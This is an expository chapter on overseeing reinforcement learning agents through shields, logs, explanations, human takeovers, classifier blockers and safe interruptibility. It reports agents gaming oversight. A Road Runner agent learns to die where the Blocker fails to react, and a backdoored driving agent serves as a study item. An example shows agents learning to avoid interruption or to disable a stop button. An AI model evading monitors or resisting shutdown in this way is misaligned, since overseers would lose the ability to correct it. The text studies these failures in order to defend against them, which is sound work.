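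The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, DQN, TD3 and SAC, can learn from actions that a different policy chose, so the executed action suits them. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, are designed to learn from actions that the current policy chose. Beside the lava, the policy proposes left with probability 0.2, but the shield executes left with probability 0.7 when its fallback is the least risky action. The executed actions therefore include left 3.5 times as often as the policy proposes it, and never include right. For this reason, Krasowski and colleagues expect the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms better.

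When an action mask limits the agent to allowed discrete actions, the proposed and executed actions are the same. Other safeguards can change the proposed action, and earlier research had no common practice for handling that change in the learning update. Among the general-purpose methods in Krasowski and colleagues' survey, eight learned from the proposed action, six added a penalty and two used the executed action.

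### The measured effect of the penalty

In the quadrotor benchmark, storing the proposed action with a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions during training for both replacement and projection, averaged over the five algorithms. The results for individual algorithms are less uniform. The next table gives the mean reward in 30 test episodes after training with random safe replacements. Values closer to zero are better.

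| What the learner stored | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Executed action | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.21 | −0.16 |

Only continuous PPO gained much from the penalty, and the share of its actions that the shield altered fell from 23% to 10%. TD3 did slightly worse with the penalty, and SAC did the same. Learning from the executed action worked poorly for PPO, as expected. The shield altered 86% of the continuous agent's actions and 82% of the discrete agent's, so these agents had learned very little about which proposals were unsafe.

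With projection, the penalty reduced discrete PPO's intervention rate from 46% to 2% and raised its reward from −0.34 to −0.24. Continuous PPO did slightly worse. Storing the executed action raised TD3's reward from −0.25 to −0.21 but lowered continuous PPO's reward from −0.31 to −0.44.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and learning from the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. The individual results support the second recommendation more strongly than the first. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that other tasks may need a carefully tuned penalty, and that an agent may exploit the changed reward. With projection, the penalty can grow with the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

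### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

A penalty can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent can reach a goal with a reward of 1 by a short route past the lava or by a detour. The reward arrives after three steps on the short route and six on the detour. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.729 and 0.531. If an engineer adds a penalty of 0.3 that arrives after one step for passing the lava, the short route's return falls to 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.459. Taking the detour is now the best policy, even if a shield had already made the short route safe.

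If the agent receives a bonus of 0.5 whenever it steps away from the lava, it can step back and forth forever. Starting from a neighbouring tile, it collects the bonus on every second step, for a total return of 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, which is more than it could earn at the goal.

Potential-based reward shaping avoids both problems. The engineer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

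F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be −0.5 beside the lava and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto the tile beside the lava then adds 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.45. Stepping away adds 0.5, or 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 after discounting. The two amounts cancel, so walking back and forth earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens over any episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the additions is

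[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. If the final state has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so it shifts the returns of all policies from that start by the same amount and does not change which policy is best. In a task that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

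When an overseer terminates an episode, the code should set the potential at the end of that episode to 0 to meet the condition on the final state. If the overseer stops the agent beside the lava and the potential there stays at −0.5, the total depends on where and when the agent was stopped.

Shaping of this kind can speed up learning, but it cannot correct a reward function that gives the highest return to a dangerous policy. To change which policy is best, the engineer has to add an ordinary penalty or restrict the actions.

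The penalty for unsafe proposals is not potential-based, because it depends on the proposed action. It is still less disruptive than the penalty for passing the lava, because while the shield is active, the agent can get the same result without the penalty by proposing the replacement action itself. To do this, the agent must know which proposals are unsafe. In the water tank, that requires the shield's internal state. Without it, a penalty might discourage the agent from closing the valve even when the shield would allow it. An algorithm may also fail to find the best policy, as happened with penalties in Alshiekh and colleagues' grid.

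### What a log has to contain

To reconstruct a decision later, a person or program needs more than the action and its result. A log entry for the corrected step could look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "lava-07",
  "step": 48210,
  "policy_version": "checkpoint-100",
  "shield_version": "1.3",
  "observation": {"column": 4, "row": 2},
  "probabilities": {"right": 0.5, "down": 0.3, "left": 0.2},
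  "proposed_action": "right",
  "executed_action": "left",
  "reason": "risk 0.20 above limit 0.05; used least risky action",
  "reward": 0,
  "next_observation": {"column": 3, "row": 2}
}
```

If the log contained only the executed action, the agent would appear to have chosen the safe move to the left. The recorded reason shows whether the shield, a person or a motor fault changed the action. The recorded action probabilities show the policy's preference for right even in entries where the agent proposed another move.

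An engineer can recompute the probabilities from the observation and the exact policy version. Storing them is still useful, because a mismatch between the stored and recomputed values means the version or the observation is wrong. If the network carries memory from step to step, as the Sokoban agent's does, the log must also include that memory.

Observations take up most of the space in the log. An uncompressed colour image of 640 × 480 pixels takes 921,600 bytes, so a robot that stores 50 images per second fills about 166 gigabytes per hour. In a simulator, the log can instead store the random seed and the actions, if the simulator can reproduce the run from them. A physical robot cannot repeat a run exactly, so engineers have to compress the images or keep only those around an alarm.

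### Checking a log against rules

A program can check a stored trajectory step by step. Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, use rules in linear temporal logic, the language of the water tank's safety rule. Their program converts each state into labels, such as "key" or "open door", and gives every rule a status at every time step. Take the rule "eventually collect the key" and an agent that collects it at step 12:

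| Status | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The trajectory obeys the rule, and the outcome still depends on what comes next | Steps 0 to 11 |
| Satisfied | The last step at which the rule is active | Step 12 |
| Inactive | The trajectory obeys the rule, which requires nothing more at this step | From step 13 |
| Violated | The trajectory breaks the rule | Every step, if the agent never collects the key |

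The last row shows why the method needs complete trajectories. At step 5, the choice between "active" and "violated" depends on whether the agent ever collects the key. No program can detect the breach of an "eventually" rule before the episode ends, whereas an automaton like the one in the water tank's shield can detect an overflow as soon as it happens.

Brindise and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. They saved the policy after every training iteration and ran each saved version 100 times. Their main rule was that an agent with the key must eventually open the door. In a sample of 25 trajectories from iteration 20, four never reached the key, one opened the door, and most of the others picked up the key but failed afterwards. By iteration 40, 11 of 25 completed the task, seven of them within ten steps of getting the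 key. The reward curve also rose over this period but could not show which part of the task had improved.

The step-by-step record also showed why, at iteration 32, the average time to reach the chest was shorter than the average time to open the door in front of it. Only two of 100 trajectories reached the chest, both fairly early, while the average for the door included many slow runs.

In a second test, an observer could select any moment in a 3,400-step Minecraft game and get the status of five rules and their parts. A query at step 600, for example, showed that the agent had a stick but still needed cobblestone for a stone pickaxe. Queries took 2.45 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a person but too slow for a robot that acts 50 times a second. Four of the five rules described game mechanics, such as the materials for a tool, so the test shows that the method can track progress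 but provides little evidence that it can detect misconduct. Brindise and colleagues leave the question of how useful the method is to users in practice for further study.

### Changing a training run while it continues

Some problems, such as systematic errors in the rewards or a policy that stops improving, become visible only over many updates. An overseer can then change the training process itself. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of eight language-model agents that supervises the reinforcement learning of other language models. Four agents monitor numerical stability, generated answers, test scores and computing speed. When one raises an alarm, three others develop and criticise possible changes. The eighth, the Orchestrator, is the overseer and can approve, defer or reject their recommendation.

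AutoRL has two ways to apply a change, which Tang and colleagues call HOT and COLD:

| | Change to the running job (HOT) | Restart from a checkpoint (COLD) |
|---|---|---|
| Model and optimiser | Keep their current state | Return to a saved state |
| Typical uses | Rules for grading answers, settings of the loss function | New training code or data, recovery from a crash |
| Progress lost | None | All steps since the checkpoint, or none if the job saves its state before stopping |

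Before approving a change, the Orchestrator checks that the monitors can measure its effect against earlier results. The proposing agents also test code on ordinary processors to avoid using expensive training time on a faulty idea. In one case, an agent proposed removing a penalty for answers that were cut off. Another agent traced the code and found that, if a certain lookup failed, the change would also remove the penalty for repetitive answers. The agents corrected the change before it reached the training run.

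After a HOT change, the system confirms that the job is using the new setting and records the step at which it took effect. This matters because each control file replaces the previous one, so a file that omits an earlier setting cancels it. The monitors then check whether the change worked as intended, and the Orchestrator can withdraw it. The test questions and their scoring stay fixed, so the system cannot raise its score by making the test easier.

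Rollback can make the same step number appear twice in the log. For example, a run that reaches step 120 and restarts from checkpoint 100 may reach step 120 again. AutoRL therefore records the parent run and checkpoint of every restart. The new run's history includes the parent's steps only up to that checkpoint, but the parent's later steps remain available for analysis.

### Results and limits of AutoRL

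In one test, Tang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a deliberately simple grader. AutoRL fixed errors in how the grader read answers and added a limit on how far the policy could drift, without a restart. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.2% over 64 steps, while it fell to 56.1% in a run with unchanged settings.

In another test, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.9% at step 190 under AutoRL and 30.3% with unchanged settings. This comparison is fairer than the one between their highest scores, 41.6% and 31.3%, because the AutoRL model was tested twice as often and so had more chances of a lucky result. Over 273 steps, AutoRL applied 20 changes, 17 of them HOT, and later withdrew four, without having to repeat any steps. A general-purpose coding agent with the same underlying language model applied six changes and withdrew three, and its rollbacks caused 122 of its 273 steps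 to repeat earlier ones.

The AutoRL model also beat the model trained with unchanged settings on all nine final benchmarks. But the problems the system monitored during training came from four of these benchmarks, so its decisions may have favoured them. On the other five, the gains ranged from 1.1 to 9.8 percentage points. The comparisons appear to rest on single training runs, and improvements often followed several changes, so it is hard to tell which changes helped.

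A third run trained a coding model for 14.7 days and failed 11 times. Seven failures needed only a restart from a checkpoint, and AutoRL fixed the other four by starting a new job or changing settings. Recovery took about 14 hours, or 4% of the run. One repair caused the next failure by introducing incompatible number formats. The system then reversed that setting and kept the rest of the repair. The model's success rate rose from 52.3% to 63.2%, but there was no comparison run, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the supervision.

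A HOT change also leaves old experience in place. If an engineer changes the penalty beside the lava, an off-policy learner's memory still contains records with the old penalty. In the quadrotor tests of Krasowski and colleagues, TD3's memory held 100,000 records, half the number of training steps. For the change to take full effect at once, the engineer would have to recalculate the stored rewards or delete the records.

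### The harm that has already occurred

Without a shield, an agent must make a mistake before it can learn from it. Suppose the agent estimates a value of 0.9 for moving right and 0.6 for moving down, and that moving right leads into the lava, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. With α = 0.1, the estimate for right drops to 0.71 after one fall and 0.539 after two, so the agent prefers down only after the second fall. A reward of −200 would lower the estimate to about −19.2 after one fall, but no reward can prevent that first fall.

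A rollback restores the policy but does not repair a damaged robot. It can also bring the danger back, because a checkpoint from before the falls contains the old estimate of 0.9. The agent will go right again unless the learner keeps the records of the falls or the engineer blocks that move.

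## Explanations and human override

A person watching the agent can prevent the first fall into the lava only if they recognise the danger before the agent moves. An explanation can help by showing why the agent prefers a move or what is likely to follow, but it must arrive early enough for the person to understand it and override the move.

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides a project into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and lists what people need from explanations in each phase. Developers can use complex, exhaustive explanations for deep inspection. People who work with a deployed agent need fast, clear and unobtrusive ones, because intrusive explanations can worsen their own performance.

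| Explanation | When it arrives | Decision it can inform | In time to stop the current action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy summary | Before the run | Whether to deploy the agent, and which situations to watch | It does not concern a particular action |
| Predicted consequences | Before execution | Whether to block an action or take over | If the forecast reaches far enough ahead |
| Value comparison, reward decomposition | With the proposed action | Whether to block this action | Usually only if the environment waits |
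| Saliency map | With the proposed action | Whether the agent may have missed something | Usually only if the environment waits |
| Counterfactual trace | After the outcome | What to change in the policy or the shield | No |
| After-action review | After the episode | Whether to retrain, restrict or withdraw the agent | No |

### Explanations before the choice

A policy summary shows how an agent behaves across many situations, often in short videos. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, picks moments when the choice of action greatly affects the agent's expected return. The selection therefore depends on the agent's own estimates. If the agent wrongly assigns the same value to all three moves beside the lava, the algorithm rates that tile as unimportant.

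*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the viewer choose which clips of an agent to watch. The system stores recordings of the agent, and the viewer uses menus to describe the start of a clip, its end and a condition in between. A program translates the query into temporal logic and searches for matching clips. In a driving simulator, the menus allow 30,000 queries. In the lava grid, a viewer could request every clip that starts beside the lava and ends in it. An empty result could mean either that the agent reliably avoids the lava or that it was never beside it in the recordings.

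*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) summarises a policy as a graph. An algorithm groups similar states into nodes and labels each node with a short English description. Arrows show the agent's actions and where they lead. Each node also displays the average task reward and average risk of its states. These averages can hide a hazard. If a node contains ten states, one with a risk of 0.20 and nine with no risk, it displays a risk of 0.02.

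The graph is also only a rough guide to individual actions. It correctly predicted the action in 63.4% of steps for an ordinary agent, but in only 32% to 34% for agents with an added safety method. The introduction to *xSRL* reports an error below 33.5% in the risk estimates, but only one of the five agents had an error that low.

Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, point out that an explanation can use either past or predicted transitions. The risks of 0.20 for right and 0.04 for down are forecasts about a particular decision, and an overseer needs them to judge whether to veto it. The time a forecast leaves for a veto depends on the task. A five-step forecast gives 0.1 seconds on a robot that acts 50 times a second, but 25 minutes if an agent sets an insulin dose every five minutes.

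### Explanations that arrive with the proposed action

A program can display the estimated value of each action when the agent chooses. An overseer who sees 0.9 for right and 0.6 for down knows how strongly the agent prefers right, but not why. Reward decomposition splits each value into the parts that different rewards contribute. The next table does this for the lava grid, using invented numbers for the parts.

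| Action | Expected reward from the goal | Expected penalty from lava | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Down | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Left | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

If entering the lava gives a reward of −1 and moving right has a 20% chance of ending there, the expected penalty for moving right should be around −0.20. The agent badly underestimates this penalty. Correcting this error alone would lower the total for moving right to 0.75, which is still the highest total. The overseer can conclude that the reward function favours the risky move, so more training may not stop the agent from proposing it.

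Shefin and colleagues train two critics, one for the task reward and one for the future cost of safety violations. An engineer can add them to a trained policy without access to its internals. Their risk estimate is for an agent that continues to follow its own policy, whereas the 0.20 in the lava example is the risk if the agent takes the safest course afterwards. If an agent keeps returning to the edge of the lava, the estimate under its own policy can be much higher. That estimate is the better guide to whether a person should take over for a while, though the risk under the safest course is better for deciding whether to allow a single action.

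### Saliency maps and their critics

One way to produce a saliency map is to blur each part of an image in turn and measure how much the policy's output changes. An overseer might check whether the map highlights the lava before letting the agent move.

The main objection is that a map shows where the policy is sensitive but not how it uses the information. The lava could be bright on the map because the agent is avoiding it or heading for it. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, argue that viewers have to supply the reasoning themselves. One of the ten practitioners they interviewed had to explain the maps to end users at every presentation, and even people who knew the technique could not tell how the highlighted objects affected the decision. Maps were misleading for the Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues, which tracked the opponent's paddle.

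Some practitioners still find the maps useful for debugging. Another of the ten added one to an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II and saw that the agent focused on irrelevant background. The practitioner suspected a misleading reward, changed the algorithm and reported that the change worked. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that developers can reasonably use a map to form suspicions, which they then test.

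Removing a whole object is a more direct test, and it revealed the Pong agents' shortcut. LangXRL, a system by Wu and colleagues, automatically detects the objects in an image, hides one and measures the change in the action probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. Suppose hiding the lava leaves the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while hiding the goal changes them to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The divergence is 0 for the lava and about 0.05 for the goal, so the agent is responding to the goal and ignoring the lava, which is a good reason to block the move.

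LangXRL then links influences across time steps and fills in a sentence template, for example "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." The test has weaknesses because the object detector can miss an object, and an image with a hole in it may be unlike anything the policy was trained on.

A fluent explanation can also mislead. One practitioner's system, trained on explanations written by human observers, generated the explanation that a car was accelerating because a traffic light was about to turn green. The practitioner doubted that the policy could predict the light change and suspected that the car sped up simply because the road ran downhill.

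### Counterfactual traces and after-action review

Saulières calls a change to the input that would have changed the agent's action a "counterfactual explanation". A counterfactual trace changes the actions instead and shows how the outcome might have differed. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method that trains a second policy to earn more reward than a recorded run while staying close to the original actions. The second policy can also follow fixed rules, such as a set insulin dose whenever blood glucose falls below a threshold.

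The developers tested the method in a simulator of type 1 diabetes and in the Lunar Lander environment. It found a better alternative in more than 50% to 80% of test cases. This figure measures how often small changes would have helped in simulation, not whether doctors or engineers make better decisions after seeing the alternatives. A trace can also be wrong if the simulator is wrong, and nobody can check it by rerunning the same day with a real patient.

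An after-action review turns such evidence into a decision. The US Army developed the practice for training exercises. Participants discuss what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to change. For the corrected step beside the lava, the review could proceed as follows:

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What should have happened? | The safety limit | The agent proposes only moves with a risk of at most 0.05 |
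| What happened? | The log | It proposed right, and the shield executed left |
| Why? | Reward decomposition | The agent underestimated the penalty, and the reward favours the short route |
| What should change? | Clips of similar tiles, counterfactual traces | Keep the shield, change the reward and test the new policy on those tiles |

The review comes too late for the episode it concerns, but it can improve the next ones.

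### Success at finding faults

Wu and colleagues tested explanations on faults they had introduced by replacing the agent's decisions at ten time steps in each of two tasks, simulated driving and a StarCraft II battle. Seven developers then searched for abnormal behaviour using LangXRL and an older system that generated text from human-written explanations.

In the driving task, the developers found 61 of the 70 altered decisions (87.1%) with LangXRL, compared with 66.2% with the older system. They also reported 33 decisions that nobody had altered. Other practitioners judged 27 of these abnormal as well, which left six false reports. Wu and colleagues give the false-report rate as 18.2% (6 of 33), but the six false reports make up 6.4% of all 94 reports. Changing the reported decisions raised the agents' success rate from 20.6% to 62.3%.

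In a further test, all 14 participants (seven developers and seven end users) controlled one of the vehicles themselves. They reached their destination without a collision in 90.3% of episodes after using LangXRL and in 68.4% after using the older system. In StarCraft II, the corresponding win rates were 65.2% and 51.5%.

These gains may not come entirely from better explanations. LangXRL had an interactive interface, while the older system's output was plain text. Each participant also used both systems, so practice with one could have helped with the other. Because the developers could move back and forth through a recording, the results support explanations for review more than for live override.

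Shefin and colleagues ran a larger study with 270 participants, 30 for each of nine conditions, which paired three forms of explanation with three methods of making an agent safer. Participants watched videos of an agent trying to reach a goal without colliding, both with and without an attack on its actions. They then predicted its action in a risky state, gave the reason for the action and judged whether the agent would succeed. Finally, they chose the safer of two agents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table average the published results across the three safety methods.

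| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agent | Chose the safer agent | Confidence of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values at single steps | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% | 61.4% |
| Graph of the policy | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| Graph with values (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% | 53.5% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation, which adds values to the graph, is the most effective. But adding values made no difference for the unprotected agent, which is the one an overseer would need to stop. When participants chose the safer agent, the plain graph did better by three people out of 90. The combined explanation's advantage for protected agents is also uncertain, because the published figures for the plain graph are inconsistent. Its results for the three safety methods are 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%, which average 64.5%, not the published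 73.7%.

Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they chose correctly. It was highest with single-step values, which led to the fewest correct choices. In one condition with these values, only 40% of participants chose the safer agent, fewer than guessing would produce, yet 52.6% of confidence ratings were 4 or 5. The confidence percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of people out of 30, so some ratings must be missing.

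### Success and satisfaction with interactive explanations

Amitai and colleagues studied how people search for a fault. They built a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and then tried to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to identify this trigger. Eight searched for clips with ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 videos selected by HIGHLIGHTS.

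After two example videos, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users included the correct trigger among their guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. Participants then used their system to check their guesses. Four ASQ-IT users ended with the exact trigger, but only one HIGHLIGHTS user did. Three HIGHLIGHTS users abandoned the correct answer for one that was too general. ASQ-IT users could search for a counterexample, such as the agent above another car in a different lane, while HIGHLIGHTS users had to hope that the next video would contain one.

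Participants were more satisfied with ASQ-IT and felt more in control. Satisfaction did not always match success, since one ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. The study had 13 participants and a researcher present at every session, so it is better evidence of how people use the tool than of how much it helps.

Users also need some time to learn query menus. In a separate test, 38 people without training in logic matched queries, descriptions and videos correctly about 90% of the time on four of six questions. Most errors came from confusing positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the condition in the middle of a query.

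### Approval, veto, takeover and handing back

With approval, each proposed action waits until a person consents. With a veto, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. The difference matters most when the person is not paying attention. Beside the lava, an agent with an inattentive overseer stands still under approval but can move right under a veto. Approval is therefore safer wherever waiting is safe, as it may be for a robot arm at rest or a language-model agent about to use a tool. A moving car needs a fallback action while it waits for consent.

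In a takeover, a person replaces more than one of the agent's actions. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes the human as a supervisor who watches the agent and overrides its actions when necessary to avoid unsafe behaviour. During the takeover, the program sends the person's commands to the environment instead of the policy's proposed actions. It should still log the proposed actions, because they show whether the agent would have repeated its mistake.

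When a person takes over a robot hand using a tracked glove, the robot may jerk towards the person's pose if the two hands are in different positions. *ROVE* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which such mismatches caused abrupt jumps and worse behaviour after the intervention. The program can avoid a jump by aligning the controls before it connects them or by limiting the speed of the first movements.

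Before returning control, the person has to bring the agent to a state that the policy can handle. If the person returns control on the tile beside the lava, the policy will propose moving right again half of the time. The program can require the risk of the policy's proposals to stay below the limit for several seconds before control returns, so that it does not switch back and forth. A policy with memory also needs the observations from the takeover, or it will act on outdated information.

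### Trial without Error: replacing the human with a classifier

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could prevent every catastrophe during training and then hand the job to a program. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | None |
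| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The program stored each state and proposed action, with a label showing whether the person had blocked the action.

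A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to reproduce these labels. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold low enough to catch as many catastrophic actions as possible, even though this caused some unnecessary blocks. The Blocker then took over from the person and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues applied it to agents with other network designs or another learning algorithm, and even to an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

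The choice of catastrophes made the task easier because the person could prevent each one just before it happened, without any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked after the human phase. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the main reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The supervised agent still attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. Switching off learning reduced the rate to 0.003, and also making the agent always choose its most probable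 action reduced it to zero. A Blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent is learning.

### The failure in Road Runner

Road Runner has a loophole that rewards dying. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. It therefore benefits whenever the Blocker fails to prevent such a death.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The Blocker did not react, probably because this position looked different from its training images. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight.

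Saunders and colleagues found mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. As the agent explores, it in effect searches for the classifier's errors, so the classifier can perform much worse later than it did in tests on data from the human phase.

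### Robots that learn from takeovers

Later systems use a person's corrections to improve the policy itself. In Hilleli and El-Yaniv's 2018 method, a classifier learned to recognise unsafe states and switched control to a second policy trained on human demonstrations. The learner then added the second policy's actions to its memory. The more recent HIL-SERL trains real robots by combining human corrections with off-policy learning.

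*UniIntervene* (2026) uses a real robot arm to compare HIL-SERL with a system that automates part of the intervention. In both, a person could take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for movement in three dimensions. Across five manipulation tasks, the partly automated system improved average success by 8.6% and reduced human interventions by 57%. The policy did not necessarily need 57% less help, because the automated part may have supplied some of it.

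A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), uses an agent that decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. Its test tasks include inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The person keeps a separate override as a safety layer. The evaluation counts the steps under human control, which measures effort better than the number of takeovers because one long takeover can last longer than several short ones combined.

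*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) presents WHIRL, a system for robot hands that learns to predict the probability of a human takeover. The policy uses this prediction as a risk signal, so one intervention can influence decisions in many similar states, but the prediction is limited by how well the person judges when to step in.

*Q-OIL* (2026) examines that judgement. Eight people who knew how to operate robots supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. They tended to take over when its progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A learner that copied every correction would therefore often copy actions no better than the robot's. *Q-OIL* recommends treating corrections as soft guidance, and *ROVE* likewise treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality.

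Takeovers prompted by stalls also limit what a takeover predictor can learn about safety. A person who mainly reacts to stalls may provide few examples of intervening when the robot is moving quickly towards a hazard, which is the situation that matters most.

### Reaction time and lapses of attention

In Pong, the overseer took an average of 0.8 seconds to process one observation. Saunders and colleagues take 0.1 seconds as a lower limit for any person. In 0.8 seconds, a robot that acts 50 times a second takes 40 steps, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 16 metres. That delay would increase the stopping distance in the earlier braking example from 35 metres to 51. The real delay could well be longer, because the Pong overseer watched a slowed-down game for one simple mistake.

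The label errors in Road Runner are evidence of lapses. The overseers were two of the researchers, who knew exactly what to look for, yet their mistakes allowed many deaths. Even if a person misses only 1% of catastrophic actions, an agent that attempts 120, as in the Pong experiment, has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of getting at least one past them.

Overseers find it harder to stay attentive as the agent improves, because they need to intervene less often. In Pong, the agent at first attempted a catastrophe about once in every 166 observations, or every two minutes at the overseer's pace. After it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it did so about once in every 100,000 observations, or every 22 hours.

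An operator can measure an overseer's lapses by inserting known bad proposals into the stream, much as Wu and colleagues did in their recordings. The program rejects these proposals whatever the overseer does, so they never reach the environment. If an overseer catches 45 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 90%. Obvious fakes would inflate this estimate. The tests also give the overseer something to find during a quiet shift.

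### The number of people needed

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The time was this short because the agent attempted catastrophes often early in training. With a pre-trained agent that attempts one every 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would take 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, they estimate at least a year.

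"Trial without Error" suggests several ways to reduce the time a person spends supervising. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, while a person is blocking them, so that the Blocker gets its examples sooner. The person could also rest while the agent is far from danger, but the program that decides when to call them back must not miss a new hazard.

Oversight of a deployed agent has a continuing cost instead. If a monitor selects actions for review, the average number of people at work is

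people = steps per hour × share flagged × seconds per review / 3,600

A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps per hour. At 0.8 seconds per step, checking them all would take 40 people working without a break. The table assumes that each review takes ten seconds and that reviewers spend 75% of their working time on reviews.

| Share of steps flagged | Reviews per hour | Hours of review per hour | People on duty |
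|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 25 | 34 |
| 0.5% | 900 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.05% | 90 | 0.25 | 1, who could cover three robots |

Covering all 168 hours of a week with people who each work 40 hours takes 4.2 times as many people, so the middle row needs 17 people instead of four. Grouping alarms reduces the work far more than reading faster does. If the flagged steps in the top row come in runs of 20 and one review covers each run, the work falls from 25 hours to 1.25, and two people are enough.

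These figures are averages, and alarms do not arrive evenly. For one reviewer, random arrivals and a fixed review time, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

wait = load × review time / (2 × (1 − load))

At a load of 75%, an alarm waits an average of 0.75 × 10 / 0.5 = 15 seconds. At 50%, it waits 5 seconds, but each robot then needs 50% more staff. Including the 10-second review, a decision at 75% load takes an average of 25 seconds. The robot would take 1,250 steps in that time, so it has to be able to stop safely and wait for the answer.

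## How learning agents respond to being overridden

An agent that keeps learning while people override it may learn unintended behavior from the overrides. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. On half of its trips outside it is raining, so an operator shuts it down and carries it back inside, and it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. In other settings, an agent could learn to disable the stop button.

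### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in the environment. A function I(s) gives the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and a separate policy π_INT chooses the actions during one, such as stepping back from a cliff. A third quantity, θ, is the probability that a called-for interruption takes effect. The agent's executed actions then follow

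π_executed(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

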